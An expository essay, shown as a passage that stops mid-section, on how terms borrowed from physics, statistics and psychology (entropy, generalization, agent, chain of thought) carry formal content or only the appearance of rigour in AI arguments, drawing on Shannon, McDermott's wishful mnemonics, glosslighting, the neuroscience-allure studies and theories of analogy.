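# Borrowed technical terms in arguments about AI: when they carry formal content and when they only sound rigorous

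## What a borrowed technical term carries with it

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take much of their vocabulary from other sciences, including *bootstrapping* from statistics, *phase transition* from physics, *natural selection* from biology and *hallucination* from psychiatry. Each word has an established technical meaning in its source field, and each now appears in arguments about what AI systems can do, how fast they will improve and how dangerous they may become. Some of those arguments use the word in exactly its technical sense, while others keep little of that meaning.

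A new discipline lacks words for what it studies, so it ordinarily borrows them from neighbouring disciplines. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, call this conceptual borrowing. One of their examples is *alcohol*, which began as the Arabic name for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner. Alchemists extended it to the refined essence of any substance, and chemists now use it for a class of organic compounds. The word's origin no longer affects what people conclude about ethanol. Floridi and Nobre worry more about the terms AI has borrowed from psychology. *Attention* in a neural network is a calculation of numerical weights for the words in a passage, while in psychology it is the process by which a brain gives some signals priority over others. Someone who hears that a machine "pays attention" may well assume a similarity that nobody has demonstrated.

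The *formal content* of a borrowed technical term is its definition, the conditions under which the definition applies, and the results that follow when those conditions hold. Its *connotation* is whatever else it suggests to a reader in the case at hand. *False rigor* is confidence in a conclusion because the term is technical, not because anyone has checked that its conditions hold.

People who borrow a technical term treat its formal content in one of three ways, and they have done all three with *entropy*. In a *full transfer*, they keep the definition and its conditions, so they can also use the results. In a *redefinition*, they keep the word but give it a new operational definition, which says how to measure it in the new setting, and they have to establish any results again. In a *metaphor*, they use the word only to point out a resemblance, which may suggest a hypothesis worth testing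 but cannot support a conclusion.

### Entropy in physics and in information theory

Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in the 1860s, in the study of heat and mechanical work. To find how much a system's entropy changes, one divides each small amount of heat that enters it reversibly by the absolute temperature at that moment, and adds up the results. Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs later connected this quantity with molecules. A gas at a given pressure and temperature could be in any of an astronomical number of microstates, exact arrangements of its molecules that all look the same from outside. If pᵢ is the probability that the gas is in microstate i, its Gibbs entropy is

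S = −k_B Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The constant puts the sum into units of energy per degree, the units of Clausius's quantity.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reached the same sum from another direction. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain one is about the next symbol from a source such as a telegraph. He asked three things of it. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. With equally likely outcomes it should grow as their number grows. And if a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. Only one form meets all three, −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, in which the constant K merely sets the unit. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

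H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a fair coin, H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. For a coin that always lands heads, H is zero because the outcome is certain.

These numbers determine how far a record of tosses can be compressed. A thousand tosses of the fair coin take 1,000 bits to store. A good code can store a thousand tosses of the bent coin in about 470 bits on average, and no code can do better in the long run. Shannon put little weight on his three requirements. He wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications.

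### What carries over and what does not

The form of the measure carries over. Tribus and McIrvine (1971), in *Energy and Information*, calculate the entropy of a tiny magnet with two equally likely states as k_B ln 2, about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A fair coin has the same entropy, expressed in different units. Additivity carries over too. The entropies of two separate boxes of gas add up, and so do those of two independent coins. Two fair coins have 2 bits between them, and two bent ones have about 0.94. If someone rigs the second fair coin to always match the first, the pair has only 1 bit. Shannon proved that the entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the two entropies, and equals that sum only when the parts are independent.

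Tribus and McIrvine go further and hold that the two entropies are the same function. They imagine mixing half a mole each of two isotopes. The entropy rises by about six joules per kelvin, or 6 × 10²³ bits, which is also the number of decisions needed to sort the mixture again atom by atom. Others resist equating the two. *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy* (2019) points out that thermodynamic entropy rests on heat and work, while Shannon's rests on a probability distribution, and proposes "Shannon variability" as the name for the general quantity. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* distinguishes, within physics, the Gibbs formula, which describes a distribution over many possible systems, from Boltzmann's entropy, which describes the actual state of one system. The two agree at equilibrium, but on this view the second law of thermodynamics concerns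 only Boltzmann's.

That argument among physicists matters little for AI, since even Tribus and McIrvine describe the thermodynamic theory as bound to atoms, molecules and energy. People outside physics most want to borrow the second law, which states that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Shannon's definition does not involve heat, isolation or time. H is calculated from a list of probabilities and can rise or fall as they change, which is why *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024) calls Shannon's measure indifferent to the second law.

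Two results in Shannon's paper illustrate this. The first, which comes close to a second law, is that H never falls under an "averaging" operation, in which each new probability is a weighted average of the old ones and the weights given to each old probability add up to one across the new list. If someone turns the bent coin over one time in ten after it lands, without looking, the probability of heads becomes 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. With enough repetitions, the entropy approaches 1 bit. The second result is that when a device with a finite memory converts one stream of symbols into another by fixed rules, the entropy of the output per unit of time never exceeds that of the input. For example, if the person looks at the coin and turns every tail into a head, the entropy drops to zero.

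To establish a second law for texts or organizations, someone would therefore have to list the possible outcomes, say how their probabilities change, and show that the change averages those probabilities. Some changes make outcomes more predictable instead, as when an editor corrects the spelling in a text or an office adopts a standard form for its paperwork. Using the word *entropy* is no reason to expect texts or organizations to become more disorderly, though many do.

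By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) applies the principle to AI, where it keeps its full formal content because a memory cell is a physical system like any other. The paper then describes waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, which does not follow. Landauer's principle gives only a minimum, and by the paper's own account real machines run orders of magnitude above it, so engineers have a great deal of room to get more computation out of each joule.

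### The naming of Shannon's entropy

According to a popular story, Shannon chose the word "entropy" because nobody understands it. Myron Tribus, who had asked Shannon about the name ten years earlier, published the story with McIrvine in 1971. In Tribus's account, Shannon had considered "information" and then "uncertainty" until the mathematician John von Neumann recommended "entropy". Von Neumann told him that statistical mechanics already used the function under that name, and that he would always have the advantage in a debate because no one knows what entropy really is.

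The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on one man's report of a conversation about another conversation. In a taped interview that Price (1984) published, Shannon said he was "quite sure" that the exchange with von Neumann had not happened. Robert Price, the interviewer, added that Shannon's 1945 report on cryptography already used the word "entropy" and likened the quantity to statistical mechanics, at a time when Price believed the two men were not in contact. Shannon was looking back some four decades, so his denial does not settle the matter either. Still, the documents favour the more ordinary explanation in Shannon's 1948 paper, which remarks that readers will recognize the form of H from statistical mechanics. The anecdote has also kept changing. *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland* (2017) tells it as a joke in which Shannon names a baby after Clausius's son and everyone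 then confuses the two boys.

Shannon's view of loose borrowing is much better documented. Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman describe the background in *TMI*, a chapter of their biography of him. By the mid-1950s *Fortune* had ranked information theory with relativity and quantum theory, though Shannon had seen a draft and asked the magazine to tone this down. One paper proposed using the theory to study birdsong. In 1955 the chairman of a professional group of radio engineers asked whether its members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that the core of information theory is a branch of mathematics, and that its basic results point in a very specific direction that may have no relevance to psychology or economics. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields,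 but he wrote that establishing an application was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required hypotheses and slow experimental work.

Shannon had held this view from the start. The 1948 paper sets meaning aside on its first page as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a love letter and a page of gibberish with the same statistics have the same entropy. Shannon was also wary of the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy, who coined it, recalled in a 1973 debate quoted by Floridi and Nobre that Shannon had found it too flashy for a collection of papers he and McCarthy were planning. They called the collection *Automata Studies*.

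### Language models and their "second laws"

Many current arguments about AI concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from simple connected units. It takes in a passage of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The strengths of the connections are its *parameters*, or weights. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how poorly the network predicts the tokens that actually came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a check,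 such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Scale* means the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. Larger training runs produced most of the past decade's gains, though since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from extra computation while a model works on an answer.

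The usual language-model loss uses Shannon's mathematics in full. It is the average, over the tokens in a text, of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of this average. A predictor that assigns the bent coin 50/50 odds has a loss of 1 bit per toss. One that assigns 90/10 has a loss of 0.47 bits, which is the coin's entropy, and no predictor can do better in the long run. Shannon's conditions hold here because there is a list of possible outcomes, a probability for each, and a source that produces the data.

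Fadli (2025) redefines entropy in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*. Fadli has a classifier sort a model's answers into five kinds of behaviour, computes −Σ p ln p from their shares, and calls the result "ethical entropy". Fadli's "Second Law of Intelligence" is that this quantity tends to increase unless developers supply "alignment work". Averaged over four families of models, the less-aligned versions ended at 0.70 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the versions with more post-training at 0.12. This is a real difference in how varied the behaviour was, but not necessarily in how ethical it was, because the formula contains nothing about which behaviour is good. A model that always gave a harmful answer would score zero, the same as a perfectly honest one.

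The law itself is harder to defend. With five classes the measure cannot exceed ln 5, about 1.61 nats. Fadli reports a drift of 0.013 nats per step in the less-aligned models, which would take a model from zero to that maximum in about 125 steps. The runs lasted about 1,000 steps, so the reported rate cannot describe sustained growth. Fadli attributes the drift to misaligned parameter settings vastly outnumbering aligned ones, which resembles the standard explanation of why a gas spreads through a room. But a gas spreads because its molecules keep moving. The parameters of a deployed model ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, and in training they move in whatever direction lowers the loss. A model's behaviour may still drift over a long conversation as its input changes, and experiments can measure that drift without using thermodynamics.

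*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (Liu, 2026) uses "entropy" in a way that is closer to metaphor, although it includes an equation. Liu studies teams of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, and proposes that their disorder grows as S(t) = S₀e^(αt). Liu calls this an engineering principle, not a physical law, and warns that equating the two would create false expectations of precise measurement. A few lines later, however, Liu writes that the formula "reveals" that disorder grows exponentially. Liu assumed exponential growth in writing the formula, and could not have derived it from the second law of thermodynamics, which gives a direction but no rate. The accompanying stability proof is valid, but only for systems that already obey the assumed equation. Liu's practical result does not depend on the entropy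 claim and would be just as useful if it were described as a result about message loss. In about 100,000 trials, between 69 and 98 percent of messages between agents failed silently, and a checking protocol cut the failures to about zero.

The connotation of decay also obscures the mathematics. Fadli and Liu warn about rising entropy, while *Entropy Collapse* (2025) warns about falling entropy, as feedback makes a system concentrate on fewer options until it can no longer adapt. Both can be right because they measure different distributions, but a reader who knows only that entropy means disorder cannot tell which change to worry about.

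## How technical wording raises confidence in a claim

Few people who read that a model's "ethical entropy" is rising can check Shannon's conditions, so most judge the claim partly by how it sounds. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several ways wording can substitute for evidence, and psychologists have measured real but mostly small effects on readers.

### Equivocation

People equivocate when they use a word in different senses within one argument. This is easy to do with *generalization*. In the technical sense, a machine-learning model generalizes if it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. In everyday speech, a lesson generalizes if it also holds somewhere else. Suppose a hospital manager argues that a skin-cancer classifier generalizes, that doctors can rely on a system that generalizes, and that doctors can therefore rely on this one. Neither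 premise is obviously false, but the conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is true in the technical sense and the second is plausible only in the everyday sense.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, warn that people who confuse these senses overestimate what current systems can do. They discuss a classifier that its makers called "dermatologist-level". It made few errors on test images from the same distribution as its training images, but dermatologists must work in circumstances that change unpredictably.

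Writing out the technical sense each time shows the problem. The manager's premise about doctors becomes "doctors can rely on any system that does well on new images from the same collection", which few doctors would accept without more evidence.

### Wishful mnemonics and the symbol test

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published a paper mocking his own field's habits. In a short review with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Paine (2009) counts three main mistakes that the paper describes and notes that McDermott admitted to all of them. One was describing the faults of a program's first version as if that were the same as writing the second. The mistake people remember is the *wishful mnemonic*, a label implying that a program has an ability nobody has shown it to have.

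A programmer names a routine UNDERSTAND because that is what it is supposed to do, and later takes the name for a description of what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's remark that this programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott proposed renaming the routine G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

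McDermott applied the same test to programs that stored facts as links between labelled nodes, such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). He replaced one label to get IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked much more dubious. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, replaces every label, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell whether that expression is about happiness or hamburgers, because the program held only three tokens and the reader had supplied their meaning.

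The test works on formulas too. If Fadli had used the arbitrary label G0034 instead of "ethical entropy", a reader told that G0034 tends to rise would ask why that is bad. The word "ethical" leads readers to assume that the rise is bad without asking.

A label that fails the test may still be correct. The test only separates what the name suggests from what the evidence supports, and if researchers have measured an ability well, the label is a fair summary of their measurements. But Mitchell points out that researchers also name the measurements wishfully. Her examples include the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, two widely used benchmarks on which machines had overtaken the human scores by 2021. Journalists then reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested narrow versions of question answering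 and language understanding, and models could often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an analysis of one reading-comprehension dataset in which 73 percent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence, only 2 percent required more than one, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

Mitchell's account of what machines could not do is out of date. Language models now answer questions about long documents they have never encountered and use the answers in their work. The earlier headlines were still unjustified, because their writers had inferred a general ability from the name of a test. But a label can stop being wishful as evidence comes in, and a sceptic who keeps calling it wishful has to consider the new evidence.

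### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings. Most polysemy is harmless, but *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a strategic kind that works to a speaker's advantage. The paper calls the version it finds in AI *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight". A glosslighting speaker uses a familiar word that has acquired a narrow technical definition, lets the audience assume the familiar meaning, and falls back on the definition if anyone objects.

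One example is "chain of thought", a method in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularized the method, explicitly left open whether the network is actually "reasoning". Yet their paper's title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Someone who reads only the title will see the stronger claim, and anyone defending that claim can point critics to the caveat in the paper.

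The word *agent* has more practical consequences. Technically, an AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop until some condition stops it. In philosophy and everyday life, an agent is someone who deliberates and can be held responsible. LaCroix and colleagues quote a headline about who is to blame when AI agents "screw up". They worry that the second meaning draws attention away from the companies that built and deployed the software.

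On their account, a researcher can glosslight without intending to deceive, and while sincerely meaning only the narrow sense. "Strategic" refers to foreseeable effects and to the institutions that reward them. They compare such a researcher to someone who repeats a political code phrase without knowing what it signals to others. They also hold that researchers who choose a familiar word over a newly coined one are responsible for predictable misreadings, even if they add scare quotes or footnotes.

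Leaving intent out lets critics discuss a word without guessing at anyone's motives, but it also makes the charge of strategic use harder to prove. Nearly every science gives ordinary words narrow definitions. To separate the strategic cases from the innocent ones without relying on intent, critics must show that readers predictably misunderstand the word and that someone gains from the misunderstanding. They need evidence about readers and institutions to do that, as well as a close reading of the word.

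The same standard applies to the plain language that LaCroix and colleagues recommend. Some of the literal replacements they list for loaded terms contain claims of their own. Under "introspection", they write that a model does not access its internal states, but they also describe research that tests this by checking whether a model can report facts about itself that a stronger model cannot work out from the first model's training data. Under "hallucination", their table gives "Output divergence from training distribution", but the main text explains a made-up citation as a statistically *likely* sequence given that distribution. A reader may also prefer "pattern-matching" to "moral reasoning" because it sounds more scientific.

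### Mathematics as decoration

Lipton and Steinhardt use *mathiness*, a term from the economist Paul Romer, for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. Vague prose then hides gaps in the mathematics, and the mathematics makes weak prose look rigorous. Many of their examples come from leading researchers and from their own papers.

The paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters during training, presented strong experimental results and a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, where any valley in the loss is as low as the loss can go. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, so the theorem did not support using Adam on neural networks. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, and engineers kept using Adam because it worked. One can test any argument that includes a theorem by removing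 the theorem and checking which conclusions no longer follow.

Lipton and Steinhardt also mention an equation from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which concerns how fast an AI system might improve itself:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" that people or the system itself apply to improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Suppose the system improves itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If each gain makes the next one harder, so that R also grows in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a steady rate. If R grows with the square of I, growth slows, and intelligence increases with the square root of time. The equation is consistent with all three outcomes, so choosing between them requires separate evidence about R.

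Writing the assumptions down in an equation has some value, because readers can see where they disagree. Lipton and Steinhardt's more basic objection is that the equation treats intelligence and optimization power as single numbers. Nobody has fixed a unit for either. If intelligence were measured by the logarithm of Bostrom's I, the exponential curve would become a straight line, with no change in the machine. A claim that intelligence will grow "exponentially" therefore has no definite content until someone specifies the scale.

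Lipton recalls that an experienced colleague once advised adding more equations to a paper, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. Kimmo Eriksson tested whether equations impress readers in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation, taken from an unrelated paper, that made no sense there. Readers tended to judge the research with the equation to be better. The effect did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

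### Experiments on irrelevant science

Psychologists have done far more work on irrelevant neuroscience in explanations. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation that was either good or circular. Half the explanations also contained neuroscience that added nothing. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The circular one was that they make more mistakes when they judge other people's knowledge, which restates the finding. The added neuroscience mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe.

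*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not raise them among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was included. Even the novices rated good explanations above circular ones.

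Later studies mostly confirm the effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and found that superfluous neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations. Väth and colleagues used the curse-of-knowledge item in a university lecture for years and collected ratings from 887 students on a scale from −2 to 2. The neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the circular one. But when they ran a preregistered online study with 430 people and all 18 original items, the neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased.

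Ratings in the online study were also noisy. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89, only slightly above the 0.20 for circular ones, which merely restate what they are meant to explain. Some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or 3. Ratings also varied about as much from one item to another as between good and circular explanations, so the results of an experiment with only one or two texts may reflect those texts more than the effect of neuroscience.

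A meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite pooled 60 experiments on lay readers and found that adding neuroscience to an explanation had a mild average effect on ratings, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the version with neuroscience rates it higher than roughly 60 percent of readers rate the version without. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations when researchers asked how satisfying or well understood an explanation was, but only 0.09 when they asked whether readers were convinced or agreed. There were signs that small studies with no effect had gone unpublished, so the true figures may be lower.

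The irrelevant science made people feel they understood the material better, but it changed their beliefs much less. People who feel well informed may look less hard for errors, though these experiments were too short to test this.

### Which part of the wording matters

The evidence is mostly against the idea that jargon or impressive pictures raise confidence in a claim. An early study found that a brain image made an article more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on that result and failed, so they repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original data, the image's effect was 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

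Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested the effect of jargon in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015). In one study of 159 people, neuroscience jargon made explanations no more satisfying than a plain mention of the brain did. In another, of 322 people, longer explanations were more satisfying, but including neuroscience also raised satisfaction independently of length. When 255 people were asked to choose between a good and a bad explanation, they generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

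If plain words work as well as jargon, then an explanation benefits from its reference to another science rather than from its technical wording. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* points out that the earlier experiments had only added neuroscience to explanations in psychology. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested explanations from several sciences and found that readers preferred those with irrelevant *reductive* information, which refers to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. People with more scientific literacy were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Of these experiments, the 2016 study comes closest to testing an argument that uses thermodynamics to explain a language model's behaviour.

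A name alone may also raise confidence in a claim. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people favour explanations that supply an empty label for the thing being explained. Saying that a model suddenly improved because of "emergence" may be one such explanation, unless the speaker also says what emergence consists of.

### Whether wording causes AI hype

LaCroix and colleagues make a much stronger claim than any of these experiments could support. They call glosslighting a "constitutive driver" of the AI hype cycle and hold that humanlike terms produce exaggerated expectations. Their evidence is a set of examples that pair a loaded term and its narrow definition with headlines that use the term in its rich sense. These examples show that journalists pick up the words. Showing that the words cause the expectations would require comparing audiences who learn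 about the same system in different words.

Part of their argument seems to avoid this requirement. They adopt a definition on which misrepresenting and inflating what AI can do is itself hype, so an exaggerated description counts as hype as soon as someone publishes it. But the claim is then true by definition, and it leaves open whether investors, legislators or the public believe the description or act on it.

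In the most direct experiment, Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) found that humanlike wording did not make people more likely to trust AI products overall. They surveyed 954 people about fictitious products and randomly assigned them descriptions with or without humanlike wording. The kind of product, in combination with the kind of wording, seemed to matter more. The result counts against treating the effect as obvious, but it does not refute LaCroix and colleagues, because the products were imaginary and someone may overestimate a product's abilities without trusting it more.

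They also cite a 2025 finding that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. That study concerns what people know, so it does not show that terminology caused either their ignorance or their enthusiasm. The perceptron is a small test of their advice to coin new words. Frank Rosenblatt coined the name for his learning machine, although it does hint at perception. In 1958 the *New York Times* still reported that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

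LaCroix and colleagues have shown that wording could cause hype and explained how, but they have not shown whether it does or how much. The experiments don't settle either question. Most tested lay readers, who rated texts of a few sentences once. Arguments about AI often run to many pages, and the people who act on them can question the author or ask a colleague. That might weaken the effect of a single word, or strengthen it if everyone repeats the same word. Few experiments have tested AI experts on arguments about AI.

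### Words from physics and statistics

Most of the terms that LaCroix and colleagues discuss are words for what minds do or are like: *reasoning*, *introspection*, *hallucination*, *honesty*. The strong meaning of such a word is the everyday one, and a speaker retreats to the technical definition when challenged. Speakers who use *entropy* or *phase transition* usually retreat from a strong technical meaning, taken from another field, to a figure of speech. Liu does this by calling the formula for growing disorder an engineering principle.

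A claim worded in technical terms is harder for most readers to question, because they have no everyday sense of a term like "phase transition" to compare it with. Specialists can settle it more easily when they agree on what the term means. More than 70 definitions of intelligence are in circulation, so a dispute over whether a machine is intelligent can go on indefinitely. Statisticians agree much more closely on *covariate shift*, in which the inputs to a model change while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. An influential paper on batch normalization, a technique that speeds up training, credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the values passing between a network's layers. Lipton and Steinhardt could point out that this usage did not match the statistical definition and that the paper never specified how to measure the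 change. By then, other researchers had repeated the explanation as well known.

McDermott's test, which replaces a term with a meaningless label, needs an extra step for borrowed technical terms. Renaming "phase transition" to G0034 removes the connotation, but it also removes the results physicists have proved about phase transitions, which an author may be entitled to use. After the renaming, a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from what the author measured about G0034. If it also requires a result from physics, the author has to show that the conditions for that result hold.

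Hopkins and colleagues returned to the subject in 2019 and found that even scientists were drawn to irrelevant reductive information when an explanation came from outside their own field. An AI researcher who reads about entropy is usually not an expert in thermodynamics, and a physicist who reads the same paper may know little about how developers train a language model.

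## When results transfer from one field to another

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, such as its colour and its crooked path. Metal points attract the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to see whether they attract lightning too. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued in the same way that the other planets may support life, because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the earth does. Franklin was right about lightning, but nobody has found life on the other planets.

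Philosophers call both of these analogical arguments. Each starts from known similarities between a source and a target and concludes that the target shares a further feature of the source. Their form is the same, so it cannot explain why one is better. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy. Philosophers and psychologists have instead proposed criteria for judging such arguments, and these apply equally to arguments that use a result from physics to predict what a language model will do.

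### Four accounts of a good analogy

Fadli's argument about entropy is a convenient test case. Fadli argues that a model's behaviour drifts because bad parameter settings outnumber good ones, much as a gas spreads because it has far more spread-out arrangements than compact ones.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted what people know about the two cases into three groups, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the known similarities, the *negative analogy* is the known differences, and the *neutral analogy* is the features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. If Fadli is right about the numbers, they belong to the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the fact that molecules keep moving while a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed. Whether a model's answers wander at random in a long conversation belongs to the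 neutral analogy until someone measures it.

Hesse also set three conditions. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the source to whatever the argument carries over, and the known differences between the cases must not include an essential feature of the source. Fadli's argument fails the last condition, because a gas spreads only if its molecules move. But which features are essential depends on the argument. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Engineers still treat heat as conserved when they calculate its flow through a brick wall, since nothing in the wall converts heat into work, but the same assumption would be a serious mistake for a steam engine.

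The psychologist Dedre Gentner gives observable features much less weight. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not they are similar. A wire looks nothing like a water pipe, but in both, a difference (in voltage or pressure) equals a flow times a constant. Gentner also holds that a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a larger connected system than if it is isolated. In the gas, the number of arrangements and the motion of the molecules together cause the spreading. Gentner would ask Fadli to show that whole system in the model, and the word "disorder" describes none of it.

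A good structural match can still mislead. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, so on Gentner's principle the analogy supports present life on Mars more strongly than past life. But cold makes it harder for life to exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to argue that one has to know how each shared factor affects the conclusion.

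Bartha's own account, in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), requires an explicit link in the source field between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over, and no compelling reason to deny that the same link could hold in the target. In one of his examples, the source is the theorem that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. If the sides are x and y, then x + y equals some constant c, the area is x(c − x), and calculus puts the maximum at x = c/2. Boxes with a given total edge length have similar formulas and a similar theorem about maxima, so it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume. The proof for rectangles shows which features matter. Bartha requires that at least one of them is known to hold in the target and that none is known to fail. Random motion is one of the features that explain why a gas spreads, and a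 deployed model's parameters lack it.

John Norton thinks that lists of conditions like these will never be complete. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that a fact about the two cases justifies the inference, and that the form of the analogy contributes nothing. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he compared them with mountain peaks at dawn. He was justified because straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows in both places. Given that fact, he could use geometry to work out that the highest peaks rise about four miles, and the resemblance to the earth was only a convenient way of explaining it.

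Norton would judge how good an analogy is by measurement. The "Reynolds analogy" lets engineers use the friction of a fluid in a pipe, which is much easier to measure, to estimate the heat the fluid gives up to the wall. Its modern form is the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St heat transfer. Experiments showed that the equation is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids. Norton would similarly ask Fadli for a measured fact about models that implies drift, and would not care how much a model resembles a gas.

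Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal rule exists, and that nearly every successful analogy ultimately rests on such a fact. But he objects that researchers often don't know the fact yet. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might emit light much as a tuning fork emits sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies in an atom's spectrum. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, because that was what they were trying to find out. The idea failed, but it was reasonable to test.

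Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the analogy is for. Bartha's criteria identify ideas that deserve investigation, which is enough for an AI researcher choosing an experiment. Someone who wants a company or a government to act on the conclusion needs the kind of fact Norton asks for.

### From magnets to the Hopfield network

The transfer of a model from magnetism to artificial memory is a successful example. The Ising model, which Ernst Ising published in 1925, describes a magnet as a grid of *spins* that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. Below a critical temperature, most spins line up and the material is magnetic. Heating the material past that temperature destroys the alignment, a change physicists call a phase transition.

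In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick adapted the model to spin glasses, disordered magnets in which some pairs of spins have less energy when aligned and others when opposed. Usually no arrangement of the spins gives every pair its lower energy. If all three pairs among three spins have less energy when opposed, at least one pair must still be aligned. The energy of a spin glass is therefore like a landscape with many valleys, and the spin glass gets stuck in one of them as it cools.

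The physicist John Hopfield used the valleys to model memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that could retrieve a whole item from a part of it. In the paper's example, the item is a reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier, which the memory should find from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from a misspelled "Vannier". Each valley is a stored item, and a partial or damaged item is a point on the slope above it, so the system retrieves the whole item by running downhill.

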